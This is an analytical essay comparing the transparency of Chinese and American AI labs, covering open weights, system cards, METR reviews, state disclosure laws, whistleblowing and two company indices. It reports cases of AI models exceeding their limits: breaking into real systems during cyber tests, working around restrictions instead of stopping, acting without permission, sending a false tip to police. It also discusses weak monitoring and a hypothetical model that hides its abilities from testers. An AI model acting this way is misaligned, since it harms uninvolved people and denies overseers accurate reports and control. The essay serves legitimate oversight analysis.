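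These categories are broad, and an engineer may not know whether officials would consider the number of chips in a data centre a secret. Businesses that sell inside knowledge face similar risks. In May 2023 Chinese state television showed security officers raiding offices of Capvision, a consultancy that connected clients with paid experts, and accused it of helping foreigners obtain sensitive information. A market analyst who publishes an estimate of how many chips DeepSeek has therefore has good reason not to describe the source. This secrecy makes the estimate harder to check, but it does not mean that the analyst made it up.

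The Data Security Law of 2021 also requires companies in China to get official approval before they give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies. A foreign prosecutor therefore could not count on getting DeepSeek's training logs, even if the company were willing to hand them over.

Employees can still discuss the dangers of AI in general. At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, the DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli said he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He said that AI could eventually take over most human work and that technology companies should warn the public. He was speaking for DeepSeek at a government-organised event, so his remarks are good evidence that a Chinese lab can raise such concerns in public. The remarks are not comparable to an employee revealing that a lab had ignored a dangerous test result.

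If employees of Chinese labs rarely make such disclosures, outsiders can conclude very little from their silence about safety inside the labs, because staff might have nothing to report or might have seen something alarming but fear prosecution.

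## Comparing what can be learned about Chinese and American labs

Anyone can download DeepSeek's newest model and study its internals, which only Anthropic can do with Claude. Yet outsiders know far more about how Anthropic tests its models and what has gone wrong with them than they do about DeepSeek's. The table compares the Chinese labs with the leading American ones on nine questions. "Leaked" covers anything that became public against a company's wishes, including through a lawsuit.

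| Question | Chinese labs | American labs |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and weights | Checkable by anyone: DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai release the weights of leading models (2026) | Unknown for the main Claude and GPT models (2026). OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss is open (August 2025) |
| Training data | Disclosed but uncheckable: DeepSeek gave V4's token count (April 2026). The sources are mostly unknown | Mostly unknown (2025). Leaked: a lawsuit showed that Anthropic had downloaded pirated books (2025) |
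| Computing power | Checkable by anyone: the type of chip that initialised V4 and Kimi K3 (November 2026). The number of chips is unknown | Unknown for individual closed models (2025) |
| Cost | Disclosed but uncheckable for V3 and R1 (2024 and 2025). Unknown for V4 (2026) | Unknown for individual closed models (2026) |
| Safety tests | The labs' own tests are mostly unknown (June 2026), but anyone can test the released weights | Disclosed but uncheckable: system cards and risk reports (2026) |
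| Incidents | Mostly unknown (June 2026) | Disclosed but mostly uncheckable: Anthropic's accounts of its models' actions (July to October 2026) |
| Security | Leaked: DeepSeek's open database (January 2025). Anyone can record the app's traffic | Disclosed but uncheckable: OpenAI's account of the Mixpanel theft (November 2025) |
| Internal dissent | Unknown: no published whistleblower policies (June 2026) | Leaked: OpenAI's terms for departing staff (May 2024) |
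| Dealings with the state | Mostly unknown, though anyone can look up DeepSeek's shareholders (November 2026) | Disclosed in part: the order to suspend Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). Leaked: Anthropic's draft AI bill (October 2026) |

American labs have their own reasons to say little about training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) suggests that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies may treat their computing power as a competitive advantage. Chinese labs have an extra reason to keep quiet about their chips, because truthful disclosure could be evidence of an export-control breach.

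### What American labs publish about safety

With each major model, Anthropic and OpenAI publish a system card, a long document that describes how they tested the model's abilities and behaviour. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into numbered claims and lists ways it could be wrong. For example, the models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

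The August report also covers an internal system called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The public therefore learned that Anthropic had a stronger model than any it had named, but ordinary researchers could not test it.

Anthropic also admitted mistakes in the report. Mowshowitz's commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several, including a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. Outsiders can't check the details, but an admission like this is easier to believe than a reassurance because Anthropic had an obvious reason to leave it out.

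### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some American labs show outside reviewers unpublished evidence. In early 2026, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI risks, ran a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside AI companies could escape their developers' control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but no Chinese company did.

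In a public review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

METR published its next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. It covered the risk that a model might pursue aims its developer never intended. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

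Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report could therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

METR then got much closer access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and a place to work. Anthropic gave up the right to veto publication of METR's risk analysis but kept the right to redact confidential information.

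That right mattered for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR did tell readers what kinds of evidence were missing.

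On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, though METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is good evidence that METR was not just repeating Anthropic's view. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, and a sceptic cannot repeat its work the way another team can repeat a test of DeepSeek's weights.

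### Incidents that became public

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the models included Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and that OpenAI had made a similar disclosure. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

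Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what its models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts. The company came across these in August while collecting material for METR's review, and found a fourth incident in them. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Without the review, the fourth incident might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

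On 4 August, the British government's testers at UK AISI reported another case, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a cybersecurity exercise in nine of 43 attempts and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report. UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access for the test, so its report also embarrassed the institute.

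On 9 October Anthropic published a broader account of unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. Claude had acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July a small Claude model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The city's police objected that it took two months to detect and report this.

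Chinese labs have published much less about such events. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, mentions an Alibaba agent that acted without permission. The institute's reviewers thought Alibaba handled the problem properly. DeepSeek may have had no comparable incidents, or it may not have noticed or reported them.

### American laws, filings and lawsuits

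Until recently, American labs chose what to disclose about safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they will identify and handle severe risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

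Officials will learn more from these laws than the public will. In California, incident reports go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from public-records requests. A developer may also redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes. None of the three laws requires a company to release its weights.

SB 53 probably does not cover DeepSeek, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Pre-training V4-Pro took roughly a tenth of that, about 9.7 × 10²⁴, according to the estimate based on DeepSeek's own figures. Later training also counts, but it would have to use more than nine times as much computing as pre-training for V4-Pro to cross the threshold.

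The California law also protects whistleblowers. A company may not punish employees who work on safety risks for telling the authorities or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger. The law does not protect employees who take their evidence to a newspaper.

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Even these two scored at or near zero on parts of the process, such as standards for investigating a complaint. Reviewers also faulted Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred a person from criticising the company.

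American labs that sell shares to the public also have to publish accounts, as Z.ai and MiniMax did in Hong Kong. Anthropic had filed its prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission by late October, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A prospectus describes a company's finances and business risks, but does not have to disclose the GPU-hours or training data behind a particular model.

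Lawsuits can bring out information that no disclosure rule covers, because each side in an American civil case can demand the other's documents. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI removed safeguards from ChatGPT over time, and their lawyers can use the case to look for internal records that would support the claim. But courts can keep such records sealed, and companies can settle before a trial, as Anthropic did with the authors whose books it had downloaded. People suing a company in China have much weaker rights to its documents.

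### What Chinese labs file and promise

Chinese labs have to give the internet regulator a lot of information when they register a chatbot and submit its security assessment. In 2023, when China's rules for generative AI took effect, American labs faced no comparable assessment before release. The Future of Life Institute reports that penalties under China's national rules can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover.

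The public can read the rules and the national standard that companies follow in their assessments. That standard is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has met its binding obligations. The regulator also publishes lists of registered services, but not a lab's test questions, its model's answers or the full assessment, so outsiders learn that DeepSeek passed but not how well.

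The filings may also contain little about the dangers covered in Anthropic's risk reports. According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addressed frontier AI risks or set out how to assess them as of June 2026. Chinese regulators may know much more than foreigners about a chatbot's political answers without knowing whether an unreleased model can deceive its testers.

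Some Chinese labs have also made voluntary promises. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks. In December 2024 DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that signed a similar set of commitments, which a Chinese industry alliance had drawn up.

By June 2026, none of these three labs had published a full safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. One of its reviewers dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". The Future of Life Institute (2025) had reported in an earlier edition of its index that Z.ai was working on a plan for existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Z.ai still received an F in that area in the 2026 edition.

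DeepSeek's December 2026 policy on releasing weights came too late to be included in the index. Its risk tiers cover some of the same topics as a safety framework, but outsiders can't check whether DeepSeek follows the policy.

American labs' promises have not been very reliable either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Outsiders noticed the changes because the companies had published both versions, whereas a lab that has never published a framework can lower its standards without anyone outside knowing.

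### The two indices

Two groups of researchers have tried to score AI companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies disclose, and its latest edition came out in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's index, last published in July 2026, measures how responsibly companies seem to behave.

| Company | Transparency, out of 100 | Safety, out of 4.3 |
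|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 (C+) |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 (C) |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 (C) |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 (F) |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai | Not scored | 0.88 (D−) |

Neither index covers Moonshot or MiniMax. DeepSeek scored only three points below OpenAI and one above Meta in the transparency index, but far below both in the safety index. xAI, an American company, scored very low in both indices, so nationality does not fully explain the scores.

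For the transparency index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The team also let companies correct or add to the record, which raised the average score by about ten points.

The researchers invited companies to report on themselves. Z.ai did not reply. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic did not submit reports, so the team searched public documents for information about them, with a Chinese-speaking researcher reading the Chinese material. Companies that took part tended to score considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company put into it. Even without a report, Anthropic had the highest score of the seven labs in the table.

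The scores are also dated, because they cover DeepSeek's R1, Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, the companies' main models in May 2025. Since then, DeepSeek has published less about V4's training costs, and Anthropic has published more about incidents involving its models.

For the safety index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best and were free to weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades in each of six areas, then averaged those six scores.

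The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire. Z.ai, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered it, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Since most of the evidence comes from companies' own publications, the institute warns that it cannot easily distinguish poor safety work from poor disclosure. DeepSeek's F in risk assessment therefore means that reviewers saw almost no evidence of testing, though DeepSeek may do testing that it doesn't disclose.

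### How the choice of indicators changes the ranking

Wan and colleagues published percentages for each subject, so readers can see how the results change with what the index covers. The table below separates 30 questions about how a company built its model (data, computing power and design) from 22 about risks, safeguards and monitoring.

| Company | Building the model, out of 30 | Risks and safeguards, out of 22 |
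|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10 | 2 |
| Meta | 10 | 7 |
| Alibaba | 7 | 2 |
| Google | 5 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 17 |

On the first group alone, DeepSeek would tie for first among these six companies and OpenAI would come last. On the second group alone, OpenAI would come first and the two Chinese labs last. Anyone who cites an overall score to prove that one country's labs are more transparent is relying on a choice about how many questions to ask on each subject.

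Meta is American, but it released Llama 4 as an open-weight model and did as well as DeepSeek on the first group. A company that releases weights has to describe the design well enough for others to run the model, so its release strategy probably matters more here than its country.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives only one point out of 100 for open weights, the same as for a public list of changes to the model. The five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones on average, but only because of high scores from IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30 points, compared with 35 for the closed developers.

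The index is meant to measure what companies disclose. If it were meant to measure what outsiders can find out, one point for releasing weights would seem too little, because researchers can use R1's weights to study its censorship, resistance to misuse and design without DeepSeek's help. But downloading a model does not reveal what data went into it or who is using it, and giving the weights 20 points would hide these gaps.

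The index can also give no credit for a useful partial disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM and Writer, another American company, disclosed the cost of building their main model. DeepSeek's figures for V3 and R1 leave out research costs, which may be why they earned no credit. OpenAI gives no figures, so a reader trying to check a training cost would still find DeepSeek's much more useful.

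The safety index has no indicator for open weights, and releasing them may count against a lab. One indicator is whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it. That is very hard to prevent once anyone can download the weights.

Some indicators also suit Western companies better. Five of the ten information-sharing indicators concern voluntary cooperation, such as signing the EU's code of practice, reporting to the G7 group of rich democracies or answering the Future of Life Institute's own questionnaire. The institute tried to reduce this bias by giving its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules. The panel also included a Chinese reviewer, Yi Zeng of Renmin University.

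### The case for open weights

One argument that Chinese labs are easier to inspect is that investigators need little permission. CAISI tested V4 on its own servers, and DePue searched the weights for signs of Blackwell chips, and neither needed DeepSeek's approval. Anyone who doubts their findings can download the same weights and repeat the tests.

Researchers can also test Claude, but only through hosted services, whose operators can add filters or close researchers' accounts. METR learned things about Anthropic that no customer could, but only because Anthropic gave it access, and the company then redacted much of what METR had found most informative. By contrast, a graduate student with access to a few servers can study Kimi K3 for as long as they like and publish everything they find.

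This argument is strong for a released model's behaviour and weights, but much weaker for decisions, accidents and experiments inside the lab. No test of V4's weights could reveal how many training runs failed, whether an agent escaped from a test or what officials asked DeepSeek to do. The labs can also end this access by not releasing their next model.

### The case for open institutions

The opposing argument is that a company includes people as well as models, and outsiders learn about the people from reporters, courts and former employees. An American lab cannot stop a newspaper from publishing an article, and it must answer court orders. It can refuse to publish a risk report, but from 2027 it will have to comply with three states' disclosure laws.

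The labs' dealings with government show both the value of these institutions and their limits. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic published a statement about the order. Anthropic's draft of an AI law leaked in the autumn, which let Mowshowitz point out how many state laws it would have overridden. If a Chinese lab lobbied its government in private, its proposal would be much less likely to reach the press.

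American institutions have not made the facts about military use public. The Future of Life Institute cites reports linking Claude to an American strike on a school in Iran. Asked about this in an interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used Claude, so outsiders can hardly expect to find out from the company. US officials also accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai of supporting China's military. Alibaba and Z.ai deny this, and there is little public evidence to settle that question either.

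Employees of American labs can also suffer for speaking up. Besides Meta's agreement, the institute's reviewers cite OpenAI's alleged firing of Ryan Beiermeister and complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. Outsiders know about these cases, whereas the reviewers found no reported cases at DeepSeek or Z.ai. That lack of reports is little evidence that no retaliation occurred there.

### Whose chips could a stranger identify?

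Anyone can download Kimi K3's weights and use DePue's method to infer which chips trained it. The result is a GB200 or GB300, assuming that Moonshot trained the model on the kind of chip that initialised it. Outsiders can learn almost nothing comparable about Claude 4, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights and scored zero on all nine of the transparency index's questions about computing power.

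Public records in the United States, such as planning documents, power contracts and suppliers' accounts, reveal a lot about where American companies are building data centres and which chips they are buying, but rarely show which chips trained a particular model. An investigator could therefore find one of Anthropic's data centres much more easily than one of Moonshot's, but could say more about the chips used to train K3 than about those used to train Claude.

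Outsiders learn more from open weights than from closed ones on this test, though perhaps not for long, because labs can keep such traces out of new models. The finding also matters less for American labs, which can buy Blackwell chips legally and have less reason to mislead anyone about them.

### Whose suppressed safety worry would come out?

Suppose a researcher at each lab discovers that an unreleased model hides its abilities from testers, and a manager tells the researcher to drop the subject. In California, the researcher could take the evidence to the state's attorney general, and the law would forbid the company from retaliating. At Anthropic, METR's reviewers might find the problem themselves. The researcher could also resign and talk to a reporter, but would risk a lawsuit or a damaged career.

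Former employees and a free press have already exposed one American lab's attempt to keep departing staff quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox published documents showing that OpenAI had threatened to take back the shares of people who left unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms within days.

At DeepSeek, the researcher would have no published whistleblower policy to rely on and could face prison under China's secrecy laws. A Chinese newspaper might not be able to print the story. The public would be much more likely to learn of the worry if the researcher worked at the American lab. The size of this difference can't be measured, because nobody can count the worries that stayed secret in either country.

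If DeepSeek later released the model's weights, outside testers might discover the dangerous behaviour without hearing from the researcher, just as CAISI discovered how readily R1-0528 complied with malicious requests. But they would have to think of the right test, and a model that hides its abilities could pass it. Under its December policy, DeepSeek is also most likely to keep weights private for the models it considers most dangerous.
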